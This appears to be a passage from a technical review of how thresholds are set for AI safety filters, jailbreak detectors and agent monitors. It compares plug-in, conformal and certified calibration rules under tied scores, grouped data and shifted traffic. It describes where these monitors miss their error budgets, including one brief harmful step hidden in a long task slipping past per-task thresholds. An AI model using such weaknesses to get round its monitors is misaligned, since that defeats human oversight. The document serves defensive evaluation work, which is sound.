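This explanation is an inference from the published rates. A large difference between the validation and test emails could have had the same effect, although both came from the same collections. Bista and colleagues blame coarse scores because two standard methods for making probabilities more accurate left Claude's false-positive rate at exactly 4.0%. That result shows that rescaling can't separate tied emails, but not why the threshold was over budget. An operator can rule out this kind of error by running the finished filter on the harmless calibration cases and counting the flags.

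Finer scores reduced the problem. When Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o with random variation in its answers, a single answer per email gave 33 distinct scores, and the validation threshold had a false-positive rate of 3.6%. Averaging three answers, which triples the number of model calls, gave 105 distinct scores and a rate of 1.9%. The conformal threshold's false-positive rate was 0.5% in both cases, but it caught 73% of bad emails with three answers and only 29% with one.

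Another remedy is to break ties at random. This raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 56% to 80% at a false-positive rate of 1.1%, but 17% of its decisions then depended on a random number. The same email could pass on one run and fail on the next, which is awkward for reviewers who have to explain decisions.

Coarse scores also make the false-positive budget a poor control. Raising the budget from 1% to 5% did not change Claude's conformal threshold, because no available threshold had a false-positive rate between 1% and 5% on the calibration set. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, describes a more extreme case, a safety filter that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The filter gave 99.8% of cases a score of practically 0 or 1. With a 1% budget, it kept only about a tenth of its detection rate, presumably because more than 1% of harmless cases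 scored near 1, so staying within the budget meant missing the harmful cases tied with them.

With BERT's nearly continuous scores, the conformal threshold's false-positive rate averaged 0.6% at every calibration size. As expected, its standard deviation fell as the sample grew, from 0.6 percentage points with 100 harmless emails to 0.2 with 1,000. A team with only 100 emails could easily end up with a rate above 1%.

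The detection rates in this experiment are probably too high. A simple classifier identified which collection an email came from with 97.7% accuracy, so the filters may have been recognising the collection as much as the phishing.

### Selective risk over repeated splits

Zhou and Wang repeated their audit of selective risk on two sets of real data. The first contains 1,400 recordings, half of them abnormal, of seven types of machine. They scored these with four simple measures of how unusual a sound is, with AUCs between 0.60 and 0.65. The second contains 1,500 images, 700 of them AI-generated, scored by a detector with an AUC of 0.835. They randomly split each data set into calibration and test halves 50 times and used budgets from 5% to 40%. A violation here means the selective risk on the test half exceeded the budget.

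The plug-in rule violated its budget in 34–52% of splits for the images and 20–68% for the machine sounds, depending on the budget and the score. If the true violation rate were one half, the observed rate over 50 splits would usually be between 36% and 64%, so the image results are at or slightly below the rough prediction of one half.

The wide range for machine sounds has more to do with how few recordings the thresholds accepted. With a 20% budget and one of the four scores, the plug-in rule accepted 3.3% of recordings, or about 23 of the 700 in the test half, and violated the budget in 68% of splits. Stricter budgets leave even fewer accepted recordings, so an unsafe threshold can appear safe by chance. For example, if a threshold accepts only two recordings in the test half and each has a 40% chance of being abnormal, both will be normal 36% of the time. The lowest violation rates probably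 come from these strict budgets. If so, they understate how often the realised risk was too high.

The selective risk in the whole data set always lies between the risks in its two equal halves. The plug-in rule keeps the calibration half within budget, so if the whole data set is over budget at the chosen threshold, the test half must be over budget too. The count is therefore close to the violation rate for a population made up of exactly these 1,400 recordings or 1,500 images. Using more splits would give a more precise estimate of that rate but no evidence about other machines or images.

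Certified rules exceeded their budgets in 0–2% of splits. On the images with a 20% budget, the certified Clopper–Pearson rule accepted 10.3% of cases on average and the plug-in rule accepted 47.2%, but the plug-in rule exceeded the budget in 44% of splits. With a 40% budget, the Clopper–Pearson rule accepted 72%. For machine sounds, the certified rules accepted almost nothing at budgets of 20% or below.

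### Many detectors, few splits

Messoudi and Mansar covered many more detectors but made only one random split of each data set. Two of their six data sets test content moderation, one tests for prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI system), one contains recorded actions of AI agents, and two test the filtering of search results. In the last two, a "bad" case is a relevant document that the filter discards. The 47 combinations of model and data set, each tested at six budgets from 5% to 50%, give 282 settings for every rule.

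| Rule | Settings with a measured risk | Share of these over budget | Mean excess | Largest excess | Settings without a measured risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-as-probability | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 points | 73.3 points | 32 (11%) |
| Plug-in | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 points | 8.6 points | 73 (26%) |
| Certified, 10% tolerance | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 points | 3.5 points | 129 (46%) |

The certified rule is fixed-order testing from *Learn then Test*. In the last column, the score-as-probability rule set a threshold but no test case fell below it, while the other two rules returned no threshold. The plug-in rule returned none so often because Messoudi and Mansar required at least 25 accepted calibration cases, a safeguard that the basic rule lacks.

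Settings within budget count as zero in the mean excess. Across only the settings that exceeded it, the mean excess was about 17 points for the score-as-probability rule, 2.3 for the plug-in rule and 1.3 for the certified rule.

Each rule's percentage covers a different group of settings, so the certified rule might look good just because it gives up on the weakest detectors. The detailed results for the 15% budget allow a fairer comparison. Both the plug-in rule and the certified rule returned a threshold in 24 settings. In those same settings, the plug-in threshold exceeded the budget 16 times and the certified threshold once. The certified thresholds accepted 73% of harmless cases on average and the plug-in thresholds 80%, so the price of the extra safety was about 7 points. (For search results, these are the irrelevant documents that the filter correctly removed.)

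The single split is a more serious limitation. At the 15% budget, the plug-in rule returned 32 thresholds, and 20 of them exceeded the budget, but the failures were very unevenly spread:

| Data set | Plug-in thresholds | Over the 15% budget |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis (moderation) | 5 | 5 |
| StackOverflow (search results) | 5 | 5 |
| SciDocs (search results) | 6 | 5 |
| ATBench (agent actions) | 3 | 2 |
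| WildGuardMix (moderation) | 7 | 3 |
| S-Labs (prompt injection) | 6 | 0 |

All the models tested on a data set share the same calibration and test cases. If the calibration set contains too few of the harmful prompts that are hard for most models, every model's threshold will tend to be too permissive. The 209 settings therefore provide much less evidence than 209 independent settings would, and the 51.7% could have been quite different with another six splits. It is compatible with a violation rate of one half but too imprecise to establish it.

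Messoudi and Mansar also kept the proportion of bad cases equal in the calibration and test sets. That proportion would vary between ordinary random samples, so their design removes one source of error that a real team would face.

### When scores stand in for probabilities

The score-as-probability rule exceeded its budget less often than the plug-in rule, but by far more when it did. The worst case was the commercial model Span-01 on Aegis with a 5% budget, where 18 of the 23 accepted prompts were harmful. That is too few prompts to estimate the rate precisely, but at a 15% budget Span-01 accepted about 465 prompts, and 61% of them were harmful. Its AUC on Aegis was only 0.565, so neither of the other two rules returned a threshold for it.

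The identity in the introduction explains how this can happen: selective risk is the average score of the accepted cases plus the average amount by which those scores understate the harm. The first part always stays below the threshold, but the second can be large. Messoudi and Mansar also derive an upper limit. Write S for a case's score, m(S) for the true share of bad cases at that score, and R(τ) for the selective risk at threshold τ. Then

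$$R(\tau)\le\tau+\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\,|m(S)-S|\,\mathbf{1}\{S<\tau\}\,\big]}{\Pr(S<\tau)}.$$

The numerator is the part of the model's average calibration error that comes from accepted cases, and the denominator is the acceptance rate. The same average error therefore allows a larger error among accepted cases when the filter accepts fewer of them. Suppose a model's probabilities are off by 3 percentage points on average, and the threshold accepts 10% of cases. If all of the error comes from accepted cases, their probabilities are off by 30 points on average, and a threshold of 0.05 could have a selective risk as high as 35%.

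Calibration can also change from one task to the next. The average calibration error of the commercial model Jev was 3.4 points on WildGuardMix and 29 points on SciDocs. With a 5% budget, none of the prompts it accepted in the WildGuardMix test were harmful, but its selective risk on SciDocs was 9.8%.

A detector can be well calibrated without being useful, because a model that gives every case a score near the base rate is well calibrated but can't distinguish between cases. On StackOverflow, fine-tuning the small open model Kev raised its average calibration error from 5.1 to 16.0 points, but also raised its AUC from 0.60 to 0.81. With a 15% budget, none of the three rules could remove any test documents using the original model, while the certified rule could remove half of the irrelevant ones using the fine-tuned model.

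### How close certified rules come to their tolerance

In the experiments, certified rules used much less than their 10% tolerance. Zhou and Wang pooled all their runs with randomly split data:

| Data | Certified runs | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic scores | 2,700 | 0 |
| Synthetic scores from six mixed groups | 900 | 2 |
| Real scores | 3,000 | 2 |

If violations had occurred as often as allowed, there would have been 660 instead of 4. The certified rules are cautious partly because they use the Bonferroni correction, which on the real data divides the tolerance among 700 or more candidate thresholds. The count is also low because a run that returns no threshold counts as having no violation. Of the 3,000 runs on real scores, 1,800 were on machine sounds with budgets of 20% or less, where the rules almost never returned a threshold. The pooled count is good evidence that the code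 works, but weaker evidence of how safe a certified threshold is.

The two violations on real scores both appear to come from a single machine-sound score with a 40% budget, where the Clopper–Pearson and betting rules each had one violation in 50 splits. The Clopper–Pearson rule accepted only 0.6% of recordings on average. To certify a 40% budget, it needs at least 18 accepted calibration recordings, or 2.6% of the calibration half. It therefore probably returned a threshold in no more than a quarter of the splits. If so, its one violation in 50 splits amounts to at least one in about 12 certified thresholds.

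Messoudi and Mansar report violations in 7.8% of the settings where the certified rule returned a threshold. Settings without a threshold count as safe under the guarantee, and including them brings the violation rate to 12 in 282, or 4.3%. Some of the 12 violations may be due to test noise, since the largest excess was only 3.5 points.

The best evidence on fixed-order testing comes from Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes...*. The models they studied receive a photograph and a description of an object, and return the coordinates of a box around it. A detector scores how likely each box is to be wrong, and the system accepts boxes with low scores. The budget is the maximum share of accepted boxes that may be wrong.

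The experiment used 41 candidate thresholds listed in advance, a tolerance of 10% and 1,000 simulated random splits. The table shows results for a model that gave 3,352 answers, 456 of them wrong.

| Budget | Labelled calibration answers | Splits with a certified threshold | Average acceptance rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 200 | 68% | 38% | 3.7% |
| 8% | 400 | 91% | 64% | 6.1% |
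| 10% | 200 | 79% | 55% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 400 | 98% | 81% | 2.1% |

For this model and two others, the violation rate was between 1.2% and 7.1%. Doubling the number of labels, by adding 200, raised the acceptance rate by about 26 percentage points at both budgets. The acceptance rate counts splits without a threshold as zero.

These violation rates stay below 10% partly because the candidate thresholds were spaced 2% of answers apart. The first unsafe threshold on the list could therefore already exceed the budget by some margin, which makes it less likely to pass its test.

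Cui and colleagues measured each threshold's risk on the whole data set, including the calibration answers. This avoids most of the noise of a small test set, but it makes the thresholds look slightly safer than they would on new answers. The effect should be small when 400 of 3,352 answers are used for calibration, and larger on their smallest sets, where 400 answers are about a third of the data.

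They also tried thresholds without a guarantee, set on half of the images so that 95% of accepted boxes would be correct. On the other half, an average of 94.6–94.9% of accepted boxes were correct. The theory predicts an average shortfall this small for a calibration set of several hundred cases, but about half of the individual thresholds could still have missed the target.

### Limits of random splits

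A random split makes calibration and test cases exchangeable by design, so these experiments can check a rule's mathematics and code but not whether exchangeability holds in use. Zhou and Wang recommend random splits as a control because, if a certified rule fails often even there, the implementation is probably wrong. When they held out whole machine types or groups instead, certified rules in several settings violated their budgets more often than the tolerance allows.

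Both halves of a split also share labelling mistakes. If annotators consistently mark a certain kind of harmful prompt as harmless, a filter that accepts such prompts will look safe in both calibration and testing.

The rates for the plug-in rule shouldn't be averaged across studies, because each study used a slightly different version of it. Messoudi and Mansar required 25 accepted cases, Goo and colleagues seem to have rounded a rank in the unsafe direction, and the email filters seem to have flagged tied scores that the count had left out. The last two differences are small in the code, but with 25 calibration cases or 11 distinct scores they had a larger effect than sampling error. If a team reports only "we chose the threshold on held-out data", readers can't tell which version it used.

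Differences in base rates also make these results hard to apply elsewhere. Roughly half the cases were bad in both Zhou and Wang's data and Messoudi and Mansar's. A service where one request in a hundred is harmful could meet a 5% limit on selective risk by accepting everything, so its operator would need a far lower limit, and far more labelled cases to check that the service met it.

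## Calibration data with related cases and repeated alarms

The sample sizes given so far are for independent cases. Real calibration sets often contain groups of related cases, such as ten prompts written from one template or several patients with the same disease. If a detector scores one case in a group high, it will probably score the others high too, so a hundred related cases contain less information than a hundred unrelated ones.

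The false alarm rate per row is also misleading once the detector is in use. Reviewers who must look at every task with an alarm care about the share of tasks flagged, and a task that gives the detector ten chances to raise a false alarm is much more likely to trigger one than a single row is.

### How groups widen the spread of error rates

A threshold comes out too permissive when the calibration set happens to contain too few harmless cases above the ideal threshold. With n independent cases and a budget of α, the number above it has variance nα(1 − α). Now suppose the cases come in independent groups of m. If two members of a group tend to fall on the same side of the threshold, they add a covariance of ρα(1 − α), and there are n(m − 1) such ordered pairs. Noonan proves that, with many groups, the variance of the realised false-positive rate across calibrations is approximately

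$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would produce the same variance.

Here ρ is the correlation of threshold crossings, not of scores. If P₂ is the probability that two members of the same group both score above the ideal threshold, then

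$$\rho=\frac{P_2-\alpha^2}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

It is 0 if the two crossings are independent and 1 if whole groups always fall on the same side.

### Two hundred prompts from twenty templates

Suppose a team calibrates on 200 harmless prompts, ten from each of 20 templates, with a false-positive limit of 5%. In one template out of three, on average, all ten prompts get the same score, and in the others the ten scores are independent. The correlation ρ between false positives within a template is then 1/3 at every threshold. The design effect is 1 + 9/3 = 4, so the 200 prompts give about as much information about the false-positive rate as 50 independent ones.

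The table compares this case with two extremes. The certified rule has a 5% tolerance and wrongly treats all 200 prompts as independent, so it leaves four scores above the threshold.

| | Independent prompts | ρ = 1/3 | Identical scores within each template (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| Plug-in rule, chance of a realised rate above 5% | 58% | 65% | 74% |
| Plug-in rule, chance of a realised rate above 7% | 17% | 39% | 59% |
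| Certified rule, chance of a realised rate above 5% | 2.6% | 15% | 36% |

The plug-in rule's violation rate rises only moderately, since it was already above one half, but large violations become much more common. The certified rule is affected more, with its violation rate now three times its tolerance. Its arithmetic is still correct, but it wrongly assumes independence.

If the team put the effective size of 50 into the binomial formula, it would at least see that its sample is too small, since a 5% budget with a 5% tolerance needs 59 cases. But Noonan cautions that this substitution does not produce a valid guarantee. The effective size describes only the variance, and the team usually has to estimate it.

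Noonan also gives a rule with a guarantee that holds whatever the dependence within groups. The rule makes the threshold stricter by a margin that depends on the group sizes. With groups of ten, a 5% budget and a 5% tolerance, it needs about 600 templates to return any threshold. A simpler option is to keep one randomly chosen prompt from each template and apply the umbrella algorithm to those. This discards nine tenths of the labels, but it needs only 59 templates because the binomial calculation is less conservative.

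Writing more prompts from the same templates increases the effective sample size very little. With 20 templates and ρ = 1/3, it is 50 at ten prompts per template and 59 at a hundred, and it cannot exceed 60. Doubling the number of templates, with ten prompts each, would raise it from 50 to 100.

The team can estimate the design effect from the calibration set by counting the prompts above the threshold in each template, taking the variance of these counts across templates, and dividing it by mα(1 − α). If all ten prompts above the threshold came from one template, the estimate would be about 10 and the effective size about 20. The estimate is very noisy with so few templates, so Noonan advises also reporting its uncertainty, which can be estimated by, for example, resampling whole groups.

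### Why the correlation of scores is the wrong number

ρ should be the correlation between threshold crossings within groups, which can differ from the score correlation that statistical software readily reports. Noonan constructs an example in which cases come in pairs. Half the pairs have identical scores, and the other half have mirror-image scores, so that a case at the 95th percentile has a partner at the 5th. The two kinds of pair cancel out, so the score correlation is zero. But if one case is in the top 10%, its partner is there too half the time, compared with 10% of the time for unrelated cases. The crossing correlation is 0.44, and the variance is 44% higher than a calculation using the score correlation would give.

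Something similar happens with real data. Noonan scored 11,873 reading-comprehension questions about 1,204 paragraphs, using a model's evidence that a question has no answer in the text. Scores for questions on the same paragraph were practically uncorrelated, but whether they exceeded the 90th percentile had a correlation of 0.064. With ten questions per paragraph, even this small correlation would give a design effect of about 1.6.

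Using the score correlation can also underestimate the effective sample size. In a simulation with 50 groups of four cases and normally distributed scores, a score correlation of 0.6 corresponded to a crossing correlation of only 0.32 at the 90th percentile. The 200 cases were equivalent to about 102 independent ones, but the score correlation would have suggested 71.

### A thousand sentences from whole documents

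The crossing correlation depends on the threshold, so a data set's effective size does too. Noonan showed this with a program that finds names in text, treating its scores on 14,041 sentences from 946 documents as the whole population. He repeatedly drew samples of about 1,000 sentences, either one sentence at a time or as whole documents, set a threshold on each sample and measured the share of the population below it.

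| Target share below the threshold | Crossing correlation | Effective size, whole documents |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.135 | 217 |
| 80% | 0.083 | 326 |
| 90% | 0.037 | 485 |
| 95% | 0.027 | 621 |

Sentences drawn one at a time had an effective size of about 1,000 at every level, as they should.

The effective size is 621 at the 95th percentile, but only 5% of sentences score above that point. The draw contains about 50 of them, which carry about as much information as 31 independent ones. Strict thresholds are still the hardest to set accurately, even if grouping reduces the effective size less there. The crossing correlation could also rise towards the top of the range, rather than fall, if a few documents contained nearly all the high-scoring sentences.

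The documents had 15 sentences on average, but with groups of unequal size the plain average gives too small a design effect. Large groups contribute many more pairs, so the formula needs an average that weights each group by its size,

$$\tilde m=\frac{\sum_j m_j^2}{\sum_j m_j},$$

which is 26 for these documents. Together with the correlations in the table, it predicts the measured effective sizes to within 8%.

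The formula is less accurate when large and small groups score differently. Noonan's other data set has 25,028 partial solutions to 500 questions, and questions with more partial solutions tended to have lower scores. The released scores were coarse, so he added random noise to break ties. The formula gave an effective size of 812, while resampling whole questions gave about 1,300. By either estimate, the partial solutions to each question provided no more information, on average, than a few independent cases.

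This data set also shows that when cases come in groups, the error rate depends on whether each case or each group has equal weight. For one threshold, 89.1% of rows scored below it, but the share was 84.1% when every question had equal weight. More data will not close this five-point gap, because it comes from the weighting. An operator who sets a budget has to decide whether a question with a hundred rows should count a hundred times or once.

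### Patients with the same disease

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, studied systems that rank possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. Their selection rule endorses the first diagnosis if its score is far enough ahead of the runner-up's, and otherwise leaves the case for review. The rule must limit selective risk, the share of endorsed diagnoses that are wrong.

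Whether the first diagnosis is right depends heavily on the disease. Across 207 diagnoses, the correlation of correctness between patients with the same disease was 0.553. Jiang and colleagues calculate a design effect of 2.91 and an effective sample size of 322, which together imply about 940 patient records. A second estimate of the correlation gave an effective sample size of 268. Because this design effect was calculated for correctness rather than threshold crossings, it shows how precisely the records can measure accuracy but not how much a threshold will vary.

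The effective sample size may be even smaller than 268. A design effect of 2.91 corresponds to about 4.5 patients per disease, which is close to the unweighted average. But the diseases vary widely in frequency, and the most common one makes up almost a tenth of the ultra-rare cases in the full collection. Weighting the average by group size would make it considerably larger, which would raise the design effect and reduce the effective sample size.

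Jiang and colleagues then tested how often a certified threshold exceeded its error budget. Their certifier uses half of the records to set how far a diagnosis must lead the runner-up, so that the error rate among endorsed diagnoses is within budget. It then applies this threshold to the other half. As described, this is the plug-in rule, which should exceed its budget in about half of splits. They report much lower rates, which suggests that the certifier also has a safety margin, and their sample-size calculations do use a 10% tolerance. They call the certifier "cluster-aware" but do not explain how it adjusts for clusters.

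When Jiang and colleagues split the records at random by patient, the measured risk exceeded the budget in 13–23% of splits. When they kept all patients with a given disease in the same half, it exceeded the budget in 11–44%. Holding out whole diseases therefore did not always make matters worse, but the upper end of the range almost doubled. A random split puts patients with the same disease in both halves, so the diseases in the test half usually appear in the calibration half too. They consider the split by disease the relevant one because clinics will keep encountering diseases that were absent from the calibration set.

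Test noise probably explains part of the increase. When the test half consists of whole diseases, it contains fewer independent units, so its measured error rate varies more even if the threshold is sound. The 44% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often the realised risk was too high.

More records would help, but many would be needed. At the threshold where the system endorses 10% of ultra-rare cases, about 19% of endorsed diagnoses are wrong. Jiang and colleagues calculate that certifying a 20% error budget with a 10% tolerance would require about 2,660 endorsed cases, and so 26,600 patients, before any allowance for clustering. Certifying a 30% budget would require only about 50 endorsed cases, because 30% is much further above the actual error rate.

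### From alarms per row to alarms per task

An AI agent that books a trip may call a dozen tools, and a monitor may check every call. If any alarm sends the whole task to a reviewer, the operator pays for each task with at least one alarm. Gao points out that the false-positive rate per row doesn't determine this rate. With a rate of p at each of n chances, and independent alarms, the share of harmless tasks with an alarm is

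$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Without independence, the share can be anywhere from p to np (or 100%, if np is larger).

| Chances per task | Harmless tasks with an alarm, 5% rate per chance, independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 5–25% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 5–50% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 5–100% |

The lower limit applies if the same tasks trigger an alarm at every chance. The upper limit, which is the worst case, applies if no task triggers more than one alarm. If alarms are independent, the result is below the upper limit, but fairly close to it for five or ten chances.

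Correlation within groups makes calibration less precise, but it also reduces the share of tasks that need review because of a false alarm. In the template example, ρ = 1/3 reduced the effective sample size from 200 prompts to 50. If the ten rows were instead ten steps of one task, the same correlation would lower the share of tasks with a false alarm from 40% to 28%, because more of the alarms would fall in the same tasks. The average number of alarms per task would stay at 0.5. An operator who needs to count every alarm separately, for example because each one blocks an action, can therefore plan using the false alarm rate per row.

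Some researchers report the false-positive rate per task directly. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026), a harmless agent task counts as a false positive if the defence refuses unnecessarily at any point. MAGE, an existing defence, refused unnecessarily on three of ten database tasks and two of ten command-line tasks. The paper's own defence had no false positives in 50 tasks across four kinds of tool. With so few tasks, its true rate could still be as high as 5.8% (at 95% confidence), assuming the tasks were independent draws.

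### Calibrating on whole tasks

To limit false alarms per task, a team can keep only the highest score from each harmless calibration task, because a task produces an alarm exactly when its highest score is above the threshold. These scores can go into the same formulas as before, with n as the number of tasks. The steps within a task can be related in any way, as long as the tasks are independent of each other.

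For example, 200 harmless tasks with ten steps each provide 2,000 rows. If the threshold is calibrated by row, the plug-in rule would leave 100 rows above it, and these could belong to as many as 100 of the 200 tasks. If the threshold is calibrated by task, the plug-in rule leaves at most ten tasks with an alarm, and a certified rule with a 5% tolerance leaves four. The minimum sample sizes for certification are also numbers of tasks, however many steps each task has.

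With ten independent steps, a 5% false-alarm rate per task allows only about 0.5% per step, so the threshold has to be much stricter. For the detector with an AUC of 0.92 used in earlier examples, this lowers the chance of catching a single harmful step from 64% to 29%. But harmful tasks often contain several harmful steps. With five such steps and independent scores, the detector would catch at least one 81% of the time. Calibrating by task therefore reduces detection most when a long, otherwise harmless task contains one brief harmful action.

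Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, calibrated on whole sequences in this way. Their monitor reads a safety score after each step of a model's output and stops at the first score below a threshold. A safe sequence counts as at most one false alarm, however many of its steps cross the threshold. They tried both a conformal rule and a certified rule.

They tested the monitors on step-by-step solutions to maths problems and on attempts to elicit harmful answers from chatbots. Over ten runs, each rule kept to its guarantee at budgets from 5% to 50%. A more complex monitor, which models the scores separately at every step, exceeded its budget at 5% and 10% on one model's maths solutions. The simple thresholds also raised alarms earlier, about halfway through incorrect maths solutions. But calibration could not make up for weak scores. On conversations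 from human red-teamers, where a general safety classifier provided the score, the monitors caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe cases.

In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) also count false alarms by task. Their monitor predicts whether an agent's run will fail, and its false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs in which it raises any alarm. They set the threshold by split-conformal calibration on successful runs to limit this rate to 10%, and note that the limit holds only on average. Average detection of failed runs ranged from 56% to 93% across four benchmarks.

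The operator also has to choose what counts as a task. If an agent retries after a failure, a reviewer might handle all its attempts together or each one separately. In one experiment, Gao treats ten attempts at the same assignment as one unit, and warns that the resulting rates do not apply to a system that makes a single attempt.

When a threshold is calibrated on whole tasks, its false-alarm rate also depends on how long the tasks are. Suppose a threshold gives a 5% false-alarm rate on harmless tasks with ten independent steps. If users start assigning tasks with forty steps, the rate rises to 18.5%, even though the detector's error rate at each step has not changed. Other changes in the tasks can have a similar effect. Gao's thresholds were calibrated on whole tasks with a target false-alarm rate of 10%, but they exceeded that rate on new tasks in one benchmark.

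## Experiments with new groups, new traffic and updated models

A threshold can miss its target on new data for three reasons. The calibration sample may be unrepresentative by chance (sampling noise). The cases may have changed, for example because real users write differently from the people who wrote the calibration prompts. Or the scores may have changed because someone updated the model that produces them. Random splits of one data set show only sampling noise. In the experiments below, researchers changed the cases or the model after calibration. Certified thresholds failed along with plug-in ones, because a certified threshold's margin covers only sampling noise.

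### Holding out whole groups

Zhou and Wang simulated six groups of cases that differed in base rate (5% to 45%), in how well the score separated bad cases from harmless ones, and in the general level of their scores. In one version, the calibration and test sets each included all six groups. In the other, they calibrated on three groups and tested on the remaining three. They ran each version 100 times with a tolerance of 10%. The last column of the table is for a remedy discussed below.

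| Rule | Budget | Violations, random split | Violations, held-out groups | Held-out groups, strictest per-group threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 5% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 10% | 0% | 27% | 1% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 20% | 1% | 30% | 7% |
| Betting | 10% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Betting | 20% | 1% | 29% | 3% |
| Plug-in | 10% | 49% | 49% | 22% |

Across all budgets, the two certified rules exceeded the budget in at most 1% of random splits and in 9–30% of splits with held-out groups. The lowest held-out rates are compatible with the 10% tolerance, but the 27% rate is not, because its 95% confidence interval is 19–37%. The rules and the simulated groups were the same in both versions of the experiment, so the increase must come from the broken assumption of exchangeability. Part of the increase comes from the changed base rate, whose effect on selective risk was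 calculated in an earlier section.

At the 10% budget, the Clopper–Pearson rule accepted 64% of cases under random splits and 62% with held-out groups, so an operator who watched only the acceptance rate would not have noticed anything wrong.

The plug-in rule exceeded the budget no more often with held-out groups, but this does not show that it handles new groups better. It sets the threshold to meet the budget exactly, with no margin. Randomly chosen new groups are about as likely to be easier than the calibration groups as harder, so the rule exceeds the budget about half the time either way. The size of the excess probably grows with new groups, though Zhou and Wang do not report it. A certified threshold leaves a margin below the budget and exceeds the budget when the new groups are harder by more than that margin.

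Zhou and Wang repeated the comparison on their real scores. For AI-generated images, they calibrated on real photographs and the output of four image generators, then tested on real photographs and the output of three other generators. The Clopper–Pearson rule's violation rate rose from 0% to 2% at a 10% budget and to 6% at a 20% budget, still within the tolerance. Fakes may have been rarer in the test set because it had one fewer generator, which would lower the measured risk. For machine sounds, they held out whole types of machine. At a 40% budget, the rate rose from 0–2% to 18–26% for three of the four scores.

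### A few hard groups cause the violations

A pooled selective risk is an average over groups. If group g makes up a share q of the accepted cases and has selective risk r, then

$$R=\sum_g q_g\,r_g.$$

Suppose four groups contribute equally to the accepted cases and have risks of 1%, 5%, 15% and 27%. The pooled risk is 12%, well within a 20% budget, so a certified rule with enough data will accept the threshold. If later traffic comes mostly from the fourth group, the risk approaches 27%.

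The image detector's AUC was 0.98 for fakes made by the generator GLIDE and 0.69 for fakes made by VQDM. At the pooled threshold for a 20% budget, fakes made up 0–2% of accepted images for the two generators whose fakes were easiest to detect, and 23–30% for VQDM and Midjourney.

Violations depended almost entirely on which generators Zhou and Wang held out. They counted VQDM, ADM and SD1.5 as the three hardest. Over 100 splits at the 20% budget, the Clopper–Pearson rule never violated the budget when the test set contained at most one of these three. It did so in 21% of splits with two of them and in every split with all three. There are 35 ways to choose three generators out of seven, of which 12 include exactly two of the hardest and one includes all three. If each choice is equally likely, the overall violation rate should be about 10%. The measured rate of 6% is compatible with this,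 since it comes from only 50 splits.

An overall rate of 6% or 10% is therefore an average over the experimenters' random choice of generators. The rate is near 100% for an operator whose users switch to the three hardest generators, and near zero if they switch to three easy ones.

For machine sounds, valves caused essentially all the violations. The best-known scores barely distinguished normal valves from faulty ones (one of the four scores had an AUC of 0.545). Thresholds set with the Clopper–Pearson rule violated the 40% budget in 63% of splits with valves in the test set and in none of the others.

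### Using the strictest per-group threshold

To reduce violations, Zhou and Wang certified a separate threshold on each calibration group, divided the tolerance among the groups, and used the strictest threshold for all new cases. In the simulation, this cut the violation rate of the Clopper–Pearson rule from 11–30% to 0–7%, and on the images it removed every violation.

It also made the detector much less useful. In the simulation, the acceptance rate fell from 62% to 2% at a 10% budget and from 90% to 28% at a 20% budget. On the images, it fell from 70% to 3% at a 40% budget.

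Much of this loss comes from the small size of the groups. Each group had 200 calibration cases, and the rule divided a 10% tolerance first among three groups and then among 200 candidate thresholds. Certifying a 20% error budget therefore required 39 accepted cases without a single error in every group, including the hardest. By the same formula, a 10% budget would require 83. Fixed-order testing, which does not divide the tolerance among thresholds, would reduce these numbers to 16 and 33, so it could recover some of the lost acceptance without new labels.

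The remedy has no guarantee for a group that is missing from the calibration set. Suppose that every group has its own ideal threshold, that the operator knows it exactly for three groups, and that new groups come from the same population of groups. The next group is equally likely to have the lowest, second-lowest, third-lowest or highest ideal threshold of the four. It is therefore harder than all three calibration groups with a probability of one in four, however many cases each group contains. Getting this down to one in ten takes nine groups. (The simulation was more forgiving, because it mixed three new groups in each test set.)

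Setting thresholds per group does not reliably keep the plug-in rule within its error budget either. Even with the strictest of three plug-in thresholds, the rule exceeded its budget in 20–23% of splits.

### From curated prompts to real users

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested five jailbreak detectors on four open chat models. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get a language model past its safety training. Four of the detectors (MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe) use signals from inside the model. The fifth, windowed perplexity, measures only how improbable the prompt's text is.

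They set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured the false-positive rate on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which contains messages from real chatbot users. The last two columns of the table show the share of jailbreaks caught on Llama-2, averaged over twelve attack families, before and after they recalibrated on other ToxicChat prompts.

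| Detector | False positives, Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna | Jailbreaks caught, Dolly threshold | Jailbreaks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
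| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

Nineteen of the 20 rates exceeded the 5% budget. On WildChat, a second collection of real conversations, 19 of 20 also exceeded it.

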